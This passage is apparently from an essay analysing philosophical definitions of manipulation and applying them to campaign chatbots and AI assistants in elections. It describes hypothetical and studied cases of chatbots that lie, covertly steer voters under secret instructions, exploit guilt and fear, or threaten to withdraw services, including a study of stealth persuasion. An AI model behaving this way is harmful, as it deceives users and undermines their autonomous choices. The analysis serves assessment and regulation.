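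Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder satisfies the fourth condition, because it doesn't track reasons, but isn't manipulative. He also doubts that we can use the definition to work out which ulterior motives matter. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He tells her truthfully that she would meet useful people there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he is interested in. Cohen doesn't think this is manipulation. But if David seeks Dina out, knowing that she is attracted to him, and gives her the same advice for the same motive, Cohen thinks he is manipulating her. The four conditions don't explain the difference.

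Part of the difference is who raised the subject, which is worth recording for chatbots too. A voter who opens a campaign's chatbot and asks about A's housing policy is in Dina's position in the first story. A voter whose assistant brings up that policy while helping with a tenancy agreement is closer to the second story.

Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo offer definitions that depend less on motive. Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation consists of intentionally using non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, a chatbot could manipulate a voter who has excellent reasons to choose A by getting her to choose A out of misplaced guilt.

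The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these definitions are hard to evaluate until they specify which reasons count. Suppose a chatbot makes a wealthy voter, who would pay more tax under A, feel guilty about children in a poorly funded school nearby. The chatbot has led her away from the relevant reasons if those are self-interested, but it may have helped her respond to them if they are moral. The definitions must also specify whether the relevant reasons are the ones she actually has or the ones she has in light of her beliefs.

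### Trickery

Claudia Mills thinks a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows they are bad. This describes much propaganda, but it leaves out tricks that involve no reasons. One of Barnhill's examples is a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener on the house.

Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, proposed a broader version in 1996. In his account, a manipulator tries to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision, desires should fit what the person thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most.

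Noggle can therefore separate good emotional appeals from bad ones, which the bypassing test could not do. If I describe starving children vividly so that you will give their suffering the weight it deserves, I am trying to improve your emotional response, and Noggle does not count this as manipulation. Barnhill makes the same point with a second story about Janice, who this time has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends a weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return the money, until she feels guilty enough to do so. He uses guilt in both stories, but he thinks she has something to feel guilty about only in the second.

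Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account and narrows it. She excludes lying and simple intimidation, which she admits is ad hoc. She also requires that the person fall short in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. Her example is an adviser who persuades a president to start a war by telling him, sincerely, that it will get him re-elected. The president's motives are terrible, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has informed him rather than manipulated him. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that got voters to think only about their own tax bills might be encouraging selfishness without manipulating anyone.

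Cohen, like Barnhill, argues that some lies are not manipulation. In his example, a stranger asks a man in a foul mood the way to the market. The man knows it but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. The stranger now has a false belief, but Cohen doesn't count the lie as manipulation, because the man took no interest in how the stranger thinks and had no plan for him.

Cohen also argues that people can manipulate without making anybody's thinking worse. For example, a shrewd beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father has his hand in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look extravagant beside the beggar's need. He gives, acting on his own values. A defender of the trickery account could reasonably reply that the beggar only reminded the father of something relevant, but would then have to give up the intuition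 that the beggar manipulated him.

#### Whose standards?

If manipulation means making someone's beliefs or feelings faulty, the definition needs a standard for what counts as faulty. In 1996 Noggle chose the influencer's own standards. He argued that there may be no objective answer, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. If the target's standards applied, influencers who did not know them could never know whether they were manipulating. Using the influencer's standards also makes manipulation parallel to lying, since whether someone is lying depends on what they believe to be true.

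Noggle accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate. Werner takes this further by imagining a man called Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. Egon lies, plays on people's emotions and does whatever else works, but by his own standards he never leads anyone astray, so on Noggle's account he can never manipulate. On that account, a campaign whose staff thought the ideal voter supported A could not manipulate voters either.

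Hanna and Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard. By that standard, Egon is a manipulator, but somebody has to judge how much fear or guilt the facts warrant, and in an election the judges will often support one of the candidates. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. The two standards also call for different evidence. An assessor using the influencer's standards needs the campaign's internal messages to see whether its staff believed what the chatbot told people. Applying objective standards means checking whether those claims were true and whether the feelings they produced were in proportion to the facts.

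### Pressure

Charm, nagging and peer pressure often involve no trick, so other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to keep on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion.

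However, plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. Cohen's example is someone who lists your options in a particular order because people tend to pick the first or the last. Most writers who discuss pressure can accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. One of Barnhill's cases casts doubt even on that claim. Two strangers seize the same ten-dollar coat at a clearance sale, and one glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other does not expect violence but lets go. Barnhill calls this intimidation, which overpowers a person's will, whereas manipulation changes it.

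Rudinow and several later writers combine the two ideas and say, roughly, that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases than either idea alone, but it does not explain why people use one word for two such different things.

### Induced mistakes

In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Noggle argues that all manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. In his view, trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call akrasia. For example, a parent might buy a teenager a new phone to end the nagging, despite knowing that the teenager should not have one.

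The account also distinguishes manipulative pressure from coercion and ordinary incentives. Pressure is manipulative when people give in to a threat or an offer that they would have done better to refuse. If the threat or offer is large enough that giving in is the best choice, they have made no mistake. In that case, the threat is coercion and the offer is an ordinary incentive.

Cohen's main objection is that someone can be manipulated without making a mistake. In the camping trip example, agreeing to go may be the wise decision once the children have cheered, yet your partner still seems to have manipulated you. Noggle could answer, with Barnhill, that your partner manipulated the situation, and that his own theory is about manipulating people. Cohen thinks the boundary between the two is too blurred for that answer to work. He also describes a friend who can never make a final decision.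 You know she will eventually choose the option that is best for her, and you badger her until she shouts that she'll take it. Cohen thinks you pressured her manipulatively, even though she chose correctly.

The dispute continues. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, followed by comments from four other authors in March 2027. An assessor cannot wait for the dispute to be settled, but can apply all the tests and see whether they give the same result.

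### The tests applied to five chatbots

The table shows whether each test would count five of the six test cases as manipulation. "Bypassing" has its strict sense here. We assume that the campaign in case 2 knows its false claims are false and that the arguments in case 3 are true and fair.

| Test | 1. Labelled, true facts | 2. Labelled, some false claims | 3. Secret arguments from an assistant | 4. Labelled, guilt and fear | 6. Threat to withdraw a service |
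|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No, if users notice the label | Yes | Yes | Only if users miss what it is doing | No |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Depends on the campaign's motive | Yes | Depends on the motive | Usually | Only if too mild to coerce |
| Trickery | Only if the facts mislead | Yes for Noggle, no for Barnhill | Yes, if users think the assistant neutral | If the feelings are out of proportion | Only if it is a bluff |
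| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes | Only if too mild to coerce |
| Induced mistake | Only if the facts mislead | Yes | Yes, if users think the assistant neutral | If users give in against their judgement or feel too much | If giving in is a mistake |

Under the strict bypassing test, none of the five chatbots is manipulative, because they all work through messages that people read and think about. A company could truthfully say that its chatbot "does not bypass users' reasoning" even if the chatbot lied to them.

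In Case 2, Barnhill would say that the chatbot lied, and Noggle would say that it manipulated by lying. Both could condemn it, but their disagreement would matter in practice if a rule banned manipulation and did not mention lies. Cohen's reason for separating lying from manipulation also suggests checking whether the chatbot tailored the lie to the user. A chatbot that gives everyone the same false figure resembles the grumpy man at the street corner, while one that asks what a user fears most and then invents a claim to match targets that user's psychology.

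Whether case 3 counts as manipulation depends on whether deceiving people about the speaker is enough. It is enough on the trickery account, because a user's belief that the assistant is neutral is false and relevant to her decision, even if everything she learned about A was true. The answer is less certain under Gorin's test, because it depends on what motivated the people who wrote the secret instructions. If they only wanted A to win, they used good reasons without caring about them, and his second condition applies.

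In case 4, suppose the chatbot warns users in a small town that B would close their only hospital. If B has promised to do so, a vivid description of a long ambulance ride passes the trickery test, since it may help people appreciate what the promise means. If all B did was agree to a review of hospital costs, the same description produces fear that the facts don't support. The pressure test doesn't depend on what B has said about the hospital. A chatbot that tells a user she will have betrayed her neighbours unless she votes for A makes it unpleasant to disagree in either case. The pressure is limited, though, because a user can close the window on a chatbot more easily than Janice could get away from her father.

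In case 6, a user who needs the service for work may be right to comply. If so, the threat is coercion, which most definitions of manipulation exclude. Someone who gives up her vote to keep a picture generator has probably made a mistake, so on Noggle's account the threat manipulated her. With a secret ballot, the threat may also be a bluff. A bluff may still be coercion, since most people would say a robber with an unloaded gun coerces his victims. An assessor could reasonably record both the threat and the deception.

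### Can a selection of true facts manipulate?

The hardest case to judge is the labelled chatbot that gives only true facts, all of them favourable to A. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a similar problem between two people. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she tells him is true and relevant, and she believes her conclusion.

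Breakey argues that Anna manipulates Bob. He calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. The persuader aims to convince the other person of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim.
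4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would lead the other person to the wrong conclusion.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

The fourth condition allows for emphasis. Time is limited, so a persuader may put the arguments she finds most telling first. Limited time becomes a weaker excuse for omitting awkward evidence when a discussion is long or repeated, because she eventually has a chance to raise it. Mentioning that evidence only in fine print also counts as leaving it out. A chatbot that writes a paragraph in reply to every question, for as long as the user likes, has less of an excuse than a thirty-second advertisement.

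The fifth condition exempts case 1 from Breakey's definition of rational manipulation. People expect politicians and salespeople to present one side, just as jurors know that the court will keep some evidence from them. If Bob knew that Anna was acting as an advocate, he could look elsewhere for the other side. A user who understands that a chatbot speaks for A's campaign can do the same. The condition does not exempt an assistant with secret instructions, as in case 3, if it knowingly omits the facts that favour B.

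But this protection depends on the user understanding the chatbot's role. Breakey warns that when expectations are unclear or conflicting, a persuader may think her role is obvious while the other person has good reason to think otherwise. That could easily happen with chatbots. Someone who uses an assistant every day for balanced answers may expect the same from a campaign's chatbot that looks and sounds like it. If the chatbot also promises to "just give you the facts", it is presenting itself as an honest broker, which Breakey thinks is what makes this kind of manipulation effective. He says it fails a "sunlight test" because it would not work if the other person understood it and had to agree to it.

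A campaign would also fall outside Breakey's definition if its staff did not believe that A is the better candidate, because it would not meet his second condition. Breakey says explicitly that an argument outside his definition can still be wrong. Such a cynical campaign would meet Gorin's second condition, or Gorin's first if its staff thought voters had no good reason to choose A.

A speaker can manipulate with true statements by choosing their order, as well as by leaving some out. Cohen describes someone who wants a colleague to get the blame for a blunder. He reports the blunder to a manager who is bound to suspect that colleague, and names the real culprit only several sentences later. By then the manager is furious, and the correction does not fully calm him. A chatbot could do the same, without omitting anything, by opening with money that went missing while B ran the council's finances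 and ending with the audit that cleared B.

A true statement can also lead people to a false conclusion. "Crime fell by 10% while A was mayor" suggests that A reduced crime, even if crime fell by 10% everywhere. A chatbot can also supply so much accurate material that nobody can assess it all. Barnhill, borrowing from the political theorist Robert Goodin, imagines a member of Congress who overwhelms her listeners with unfamiliar programmes and acronyms. When they are exhausted and grateful for a simple interpretation, she shows them a chart with a red line pointing down and tells them that the economy will tank if the bill passes.

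A chatbot can also sway voters with irrelevant truths. Suppose B went through a bitter divorce twenty years ago, and the campaign knows this has no bearing on the office but has found that it moves voters. A chatbot that keeps returning to the divorce suppresses no evidence, so Breakey's definition does not apply. On Noggle's account, this is clearly trickery, because the campaign is drawing attention to something it knows does not matter.

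Cohen would go further and count some sequences as manipulation even though every step is reasonable. Suppose Daphne wants Gabby to choose an option that benefits Daphne, and Gabby has no preference either way. Daphne recommends a smaller step first, then another, with good arguments each time, until the last step seems natural. Gabby never reasons badly, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her, because Gabby did not know there was a plan. A campaign chatbot might get a user to agree that rents are too high, then that the council should build more homes, and only then mention that A has promised to build them. The intuition that this is manipulation is weaker, because teachers and barristers also build up to their conclusions, and a user who has read the label knows roughly where the conversation is heading.

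A fact-checker who checked each of the chatbot's sentences separately would pass all of these examples. To judge case 1, an assessor has to read whole conversations and list the accurate facts that a voter would probably have wanted but did not get. The most revealing passages will probably be those where a user asks directly for the best argument against A. A chatbot labelled as an advocate may decline to make its opponent's case if it says that it is declining. If it replies that there is no serious argument against A when the campaign knows of one, it has lied and no longer belongs in case 1.

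## Choosing a working definition

The tests for manipulation give different results for most of the chatbots, so an assessor has to pick a definition and defend the choice. Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) asks what people are disagreeing about when they dispute the word's meaning. They might be describing their intuitions or how most people use the word, but both vary. Sunstein compares defining the word to interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it, in which a good reading has to fit existing practice and make the best sense of it.

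A working definition of manipulation should stay close enough to ordinary usage that readers won't misunderstand the verdict, and it should fit the purpose of the assessment so that the verdict is useful. The assessor has to decide whether manipulation requires intention, whether it is wrong by definition, and whether an attempt has to succeed to count. There may be no single definition that works.

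### Must someone intend the influence?

Gorin, Hanna and Renzo all define manipulation as something a person does deliberately. One reason to agree is that intention affects blame, as it does with lying. Sunstein remembers a man from a mental hospital who used to visit his father's construction company and hand over large cheques, saying he had the funds to cover them. His claim was false, but he wasn't exactly lying, and nobody would be as angry with him as with a swindler.

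A working definition must also specify what a manipulator has to intend. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk distinguishes aiming to give someone a faulty belief from aiming to give them a particular belief, which may happen to be faulty. A campaign manager who wants people to vote for A, and never asks whether the chatbot's claims are true, has only the second aim. Marcia Baron thinks this can be enough. In her view, manipulation requires only that you aim to get people to do what you want and are reckless about how you do it, and you need not be aware of that aim.

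Kate Manne goes further with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Those who hold that manipulation strictly requires intention can deny that Joan is manipulative, but they would find it harder to deny that small children sometimes are, even when they are too young to form complicated plans about other people's minds.

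#### Carelessness

Klenk's own proposal is that a manipulator wants people to change their minds but, unlike a persuader, doesn't care whether they do so because they see reasons to. The manipulator offers reasons only if they happen to work. Klenk compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech with no regard for whether it is true.

He gives two conditions, and an influencer who fails either of them is manipulating:

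1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the other person, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. The method that the influencer chooses would reveal reasons to the other person.

A method "reveals reasons" if it makes people more likely to recognise and respond to the reasons they have. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can.

Suppose A's campaign tests two scripts. One explains A's plan for the hospital, and the other makes users feel guilty about their elderly neighbours. The guilt script wins more votes, so the staff adopt it without asking why it works. They fail the first condition, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone. They would also have failed if the explanation had won more votes, because they would have dropped it for any script that worked better. That second result is hard to accept, since the users would have received only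 a good explanation.

Read literally, the second condition would count a conscientious campaign as manipulative if its honest explanation merely confused people. Klenk also seems unsure about a case that his conditions ought to settle. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart distrusts all of its sources. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. This shows Bart none of the real reasons to vote for Biden, yet Klenk hesitates to call it manipulation.

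The account has a practical advantage for assessors. Intentions are hard to prove, but Klenk's first condition concerns what the influencer would have done in other circumstances, and campaigns that test their messages leave evidence of this. For example, a campaign that once dropped a successful script because it misled people has shown some care about its methods.

#### Definitions written for AI systems

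Researchers who study AI have to describe influence by a system that may not have intentions in the human sense. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use four dimensions:

- *Incentive*: influencing people in a certain way would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
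- *Covertness*: people are unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for systems that reliably act on their incentives, so having an incentive is not enough. For example, a video service trained to maximise viewing time has an incentive to draw people into long series, because viewers who have already watched several episodes feel committed, but it may never learn to do this. The researchers stress that the term implies nothing about whether a machine has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

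Measuring this sort of intent is difficult. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. To apply that test, researchers need to know the system's goals and its model of the world, which they cannot directly observe in a language model. They can instead change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If an assistant switches from economic arguments to personal ones whenever a test user loses interest, and always ends up recommending A, it is behaving as though votes for A were its objective. If it only describes A's policies more warmly, whatever the user does, the test provides no evidence of that objective.

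Carroll and colleagues see problems with including intent in a definition and with leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent, or agreed level of it that would be sufficient. But if the definition leaves intent out, a system trying behaviours at random would count as manipulative if it once did something covert and harmful by chance. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also use intent to separate purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation.

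Including harm in the definition of manipulation makes it political. To find out whether a system harmed people by changing their views, researchers need an idea of how those views would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues ask what would follow if people would naturally have moved left or right. Some researchers avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence by AI as manipulation, but that would include a tutoring program that chooses exercises to help a student understand mathematics.

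More recent work often uses a narrower definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. Like other definitions based on hidden influence, it covers case 3 but not an open appeal to guilt.

#### Whose intention?

A chatbot's developer trains the model, and a deployer, such as a campaign or a newspaper, puts it into a product and writes its instructions. The model may also pursue something that neither of them wanted. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention could come from its designers, the purpose of the product or the user. The paper also considers asking instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does.

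In case 3, the campaign that wrote the secret instructions intends to influence votes, but the developer may know nothing about them. A developer could also train a model to favour A, and a newspaper unaware of this could use it to answer readers' questions. An assessor who looked only at the newspaper would find no intention to influence votes, so the assessor has to check everyone involved, and the verdict should name whoever had the intention.

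Sometimes an assessor will find nobody who intended to manipulate voters. The assessor could then conclude that no manipulation took place, or that manipulation does not require intent. One compromise, which Jongepier and Klenk describe in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* and attribute to Pepp and colleagues, is to talk as if machines could manipulate, even if they cannot literally do so. Another comes from Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue in the same collection that manipulation by platforms that maximise engagement is an emergent effect that nobody can trace to any individual's intentions. Both ideas let people keep using the word "manipulation", but readers will still look for someone to blame.

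### Assistants that lean without anyone intending it

Case 5, in which an assistant's answers favour A by accident, is realistic. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 language models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each. Sixteen of them chose Biden every time. The models also refused to answer 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, compared with 17% of the same questions about Trump's.

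The researchers then had 695 registered American voters each discuss the candidates' policies with one of three models over five exchanges. They did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. His lead in voting preferences grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead could grow by more than the average did because anyone who moved even slightly away from 50 counted as a voter for one side.

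A further 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead of using a chatbot. Compared with them, users of the three models moved towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points. This is reasonable evidence that the conversations changed what people said, but weaker evidence that the models' political leaning was responsible. GPT-4, the least pro-Biden of the three, had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between models were well within the margin of error. But people who began undecided moved further towards Biden when the model's replies were more favourable to him. A comparison with a balanced chatbot would have separated the effect of the leaning from that of the conversation itself.

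*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the leaning, because its participants only read a text. The 1,912 participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o had written with no political instructions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

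Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers told GPT-4o to take a liberal perspective, the average was 3.67, so the accidental leaning had about half the effect of the deliberate one. The result is fairly fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no clear effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives analyzed separately. The study also covered only two historical events, did not measure votes, and used Wikipedia as its baseline, which is not perfectly neutral.

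Researchers have also studied the effects of biases they introduced on purpose. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with help from a biased autocomplete tool, and their attitudes shifted. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Science News that such influence was "the subtlest of manipulations". Someone using the tool would have had the same experience if the bias had been an accident. Anyone who thinks manipulation is mainly about what happens to the user will therefore want to treat deliberate and accidental bias alike.

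#### Recommendations in the 2026 midterms

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found that voters were using AI before the US midterm elections to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes several of them. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. When Claude declined, she asked for progressive sources, strategic options and a way to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude then advised her to vote for Karen Bass instead of Nithya Raman. In Georgia, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. After some resistance, it suggested Brad Raffensperger.

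These recommendations may well have influenced votes, but they are poor examples of manipulation. Taylor and Johnson asked for advice, and the chatbots based it on the voters' stated aims. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can meaningfully consent to influence. The advice could still have been bad, and Johnson was "not sure that everything was correct".

Case 5 is closer to a problem that the political scientist Yamil Velez raised in the same article. He thinks chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. A voter who asks which candidate is closest to her views might then be told about A when B is closer. Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. A campaign can therefore deliberately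 seek an advantage that began by accident. But publishing bullet points is not deceptive, so the campaign's intention does not settle whether this is manipulation.

Errors can also bias an answer. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the election that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong as well as recommending candidates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by Forum AI, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because the 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, we can't tell from it how many answers favoured a candidate. The test also did not measure how the answers affected voters.

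If manipulation requires an intention to influence votes, case 5 is not manipulation. If carelessness is enough, the answer depends on what the developer knew and did. Potter and colleagues examined three models before the final stages of training, and two of them chose Biden less often than their finished versions did. Something in those stages probably strengthened the leaning, though the researchers could not identify what. A developer in early 2023 might not have known about the problem. By 2026 the research was public, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had said that users should get "comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses" on politics. A company that still did not test for a leaning before an election could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

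### Is manipulation wrong by definition?

Allen Wood objects to moralized definitions of manipulation, which make condemnation part of the word's meaning. He compares them with the definition of murder as wrongful homicide. Under that definition, nobody can establish that a killing was murder without first establishing that it was wrong. If manipulation likewise means wrongful influence, then it is circular to argue that a chatbot wronged voters because it manipulated them.

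This argument is especially strong for elections. Supporters of A and B are likely to disagree about which tactics are justified, so under a moralized definition they would also have to disagree about whether manipulation took place.

The main argument for including wrongness in the definition is that "manipulative" seems to carry a judgement, as "cruel" and "generous" do. Sunstein rejects this view because a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect him from a serious risk. As a compromise, his own definitions leave out wrongness but pick out features that help explain why manipulation is usually wrong. Wood's objection does not apply to definitions like these, since an assessor can establish that a chatbot deceived someone before deciding whether the deception was wrong.

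Shlomo Cohen takes the most permissive view, that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He counts as manipulation many of the small non-rational influences that make social life easier, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly. He thinks manipulation seems bad because people have the most extreme examples in mind. His claim about what is typical depends heavily on how many of these everyday influences count as manipulation. A critic who excluded them could accept everything Cohen says about their value and still think that manipulation is typically bad.

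Sunstein's examples include a campaign advertisement with ugly photographs of an opponent, terrifying music and accurate quotations taken out of context. Another is a government health warning with frightening pictures of people dying from smoking. With a non-moralized definition, someone can say that both use fear to change behaviour but only the advertisement is wrong. Because readers may still take "manipulation" as an accusation, an assessor who uses it neutrally should say so wherever the verdict appears, including in the summary.

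### An attempt or a success?

"Manipulate" could cover failed attempts, as "lie" does, or only successful ones, as "deceive" does on the standard definition, which requires that someone believe something false as a result. Noggle's 1996 definition covers any "attempt" to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions astray, whereas Barnhill's requires that the person "falls short", so the influence has to work.

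Whether manipulation is defined as an attempt or a success matters when an attempt has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to argue covertly about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, users' attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. If an attempt is enough, the researchers arranged for the chatbot to manipulate all of these users, but if manipulation requires success, they may have manipulated very few.

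Anyone who chooses the success sense must also specify which effect the attempt must achieve. A chatbot might frighten a voter with a false story about B without changing her vote, and so without changing the election. It would still have given her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, which satisfies Barnhill's definition if this is typically against her interests.

When a chatbot combines good arguments with manipulation, its total effect on votes can overstate the effect of the manipulation. Suppose that 500 people in 1,000 vote for candidate A after a chat about cooking, 508 after a factual chat about A, and 510 after the same factual chat with a guilt trip added. The manipulative chatbot won ten votes, but the guilt trip accounts for only two of them, so it would be false to say that manipulation won ten votes. Without the figure for the factual chat, no one could tell how many of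 the ten came from the guilt trip.

Rules about conduct usually work better with the attempt sense. An official can read a chatbot's instructions before polling day, and a campaign that tries to deceive voters should not escape blame because it failed. But a claim that manipulation changed votes requires the success sense, so evidence of an attempt is not enough to support it. The choice also affects case 5, where nobody attempts anything, so it counts as manipulation only if the definition concerns results or carelessness.

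### Is one definition possible?

One reason to doubt it is Felicia Ackerman's idea of "combinatorial vagueness", that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. The word "bald" is vague only about how little hair is enough, but influences can be manipulative in different ways. The assistant in case 3 seems manipulative because it deceives, though it applies no pressure. The chatbot in case 4 also seems manipulative, but it may be applying pressure without deceiving anyone.

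Cohen develops the idea by treating manipulation as a cluster concept, which covers whatever sufficiently resembles the clearest examples. What unites them, he argues, is a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more an influence has features such as these:

- The influencer intends to work the person like a mechanism.
- The influencer gets into the person's head.
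- The influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It is not transparent.
- It has effects that the person does not want.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

An assistant that learns that a user fears losing her home, and secretly works A's housing policy into advice about her rent, has most of these features. A labelled chatbot that recites A's achievements has few or none. Cases in between can't be classified using the cluster until somebody decides how many features are enough. If the threshold were at least three of the six, 42 combinations would qualify, even ignoring that transparency and vulnerability come in degrees.

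Other writers think practical work can go ahead without a full definition. Barnhill recommends identifying the feature that made people call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right, so the useful question is which right. Her critics reply that she needs to find an independent right behind every wrongful case. Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it identifies the forms governments should regulate.

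Barnhill's advice is easy to apply to case 3. A reporter could write that the assistant argued for A without telling users that it had instructions to do so, rather than that it "manipulated voters". Readers could accept that sentence without agreeing on a theory of manipulation, and the campaign would have to answer a specific charge. However, a list of known objectionable features may miss new ones. An AI system that tries out thousands of messages could find an effective tactic that nobody had thought to name. An assessor who works from a list should therefore also read some conversations to look for tactics that aren't on it.

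### Three working definitions and their verdicts

The following definitions are all non-moralized, and all of them treat coercion separately.

1. *Deliberate manipulation*: someone tries to change how people vote by deceiving them, or by pressure that falls short of coercion.
2. *Careless manipulation*: someone who builds or runs an AI system lets it influence votes without taking care that it helps users to see reasons for their choice.
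3. *Manipulated votes*: an AI system changes how a person votes by means of a false belief, a feeling that the facts do not justify, or pressure short of coercion, whether or not anyone intended this.

The definition of deliberate manipulation suits an accusation against a campaign or a company. The main evidence for deliberate manipulation is what people wrote in the system's instructions and in messages to one another. The definition of careless manipulation, adapted from Klenk's account, suits an audit of a product before an election, because it focuses on what the developer and deployer tested and what they did about the results. The definition of manipulated votes suits an estimate of how much manipulation affected an election, and it requires an experiment or something close to one.

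| Case | Deliberate manipulation | Careless manipulation | Manipulated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labelled, true facts | No, unless the campaign selects facts to mislead | Only if the campaign doesn't care whether the facts inform users | Only if the selection leaves users with a false belief that changes their vote |
| 2. Labelled, some false claims | Yes, if the campaign knows they are false | Yes, if the campaign knows or did not check | Yes, for votes that the false claims changed |
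| 3. Secret arguments from an assistant | Yes | Probably, because the secrecy hides a reason for caution | Yes, for votes that depended on thinking the assistant neutral |
| 4. Labelled, guilt and fear | Yes, if the campaign means to pressure users or mislead them about the danger | Yes, if the campaign uses guilt and fear only because they work | Yes, for votes changed by pressure or unjustified feelings |
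| 5. Unintended leaning | No | Yes, if the developer ignored a leaning it could have foreseen | Only if the leaning misleads users and this changes their vote |
| 6. Threat to withdraw a service | Only if too mild to coerce | Only if too mild to coerce | Only if too mild to coerce and it changes the vote |

Case 2 is the easiest to judge, since a campaign that knowingly spreads falsehoods meets the first two definitions and will meet the third if any of the falsehoods change votes. The choice of definition matters most in case 5. A rule against deliberate manipulation would not apply to a popular assistant with an accidental political leaning, even if it changed far more votes than a dishonest campaign chatbot that few people used. A study of manipulated votes could include the assistant, but would give no grounds for accusing its developer of deliberate manipulation.

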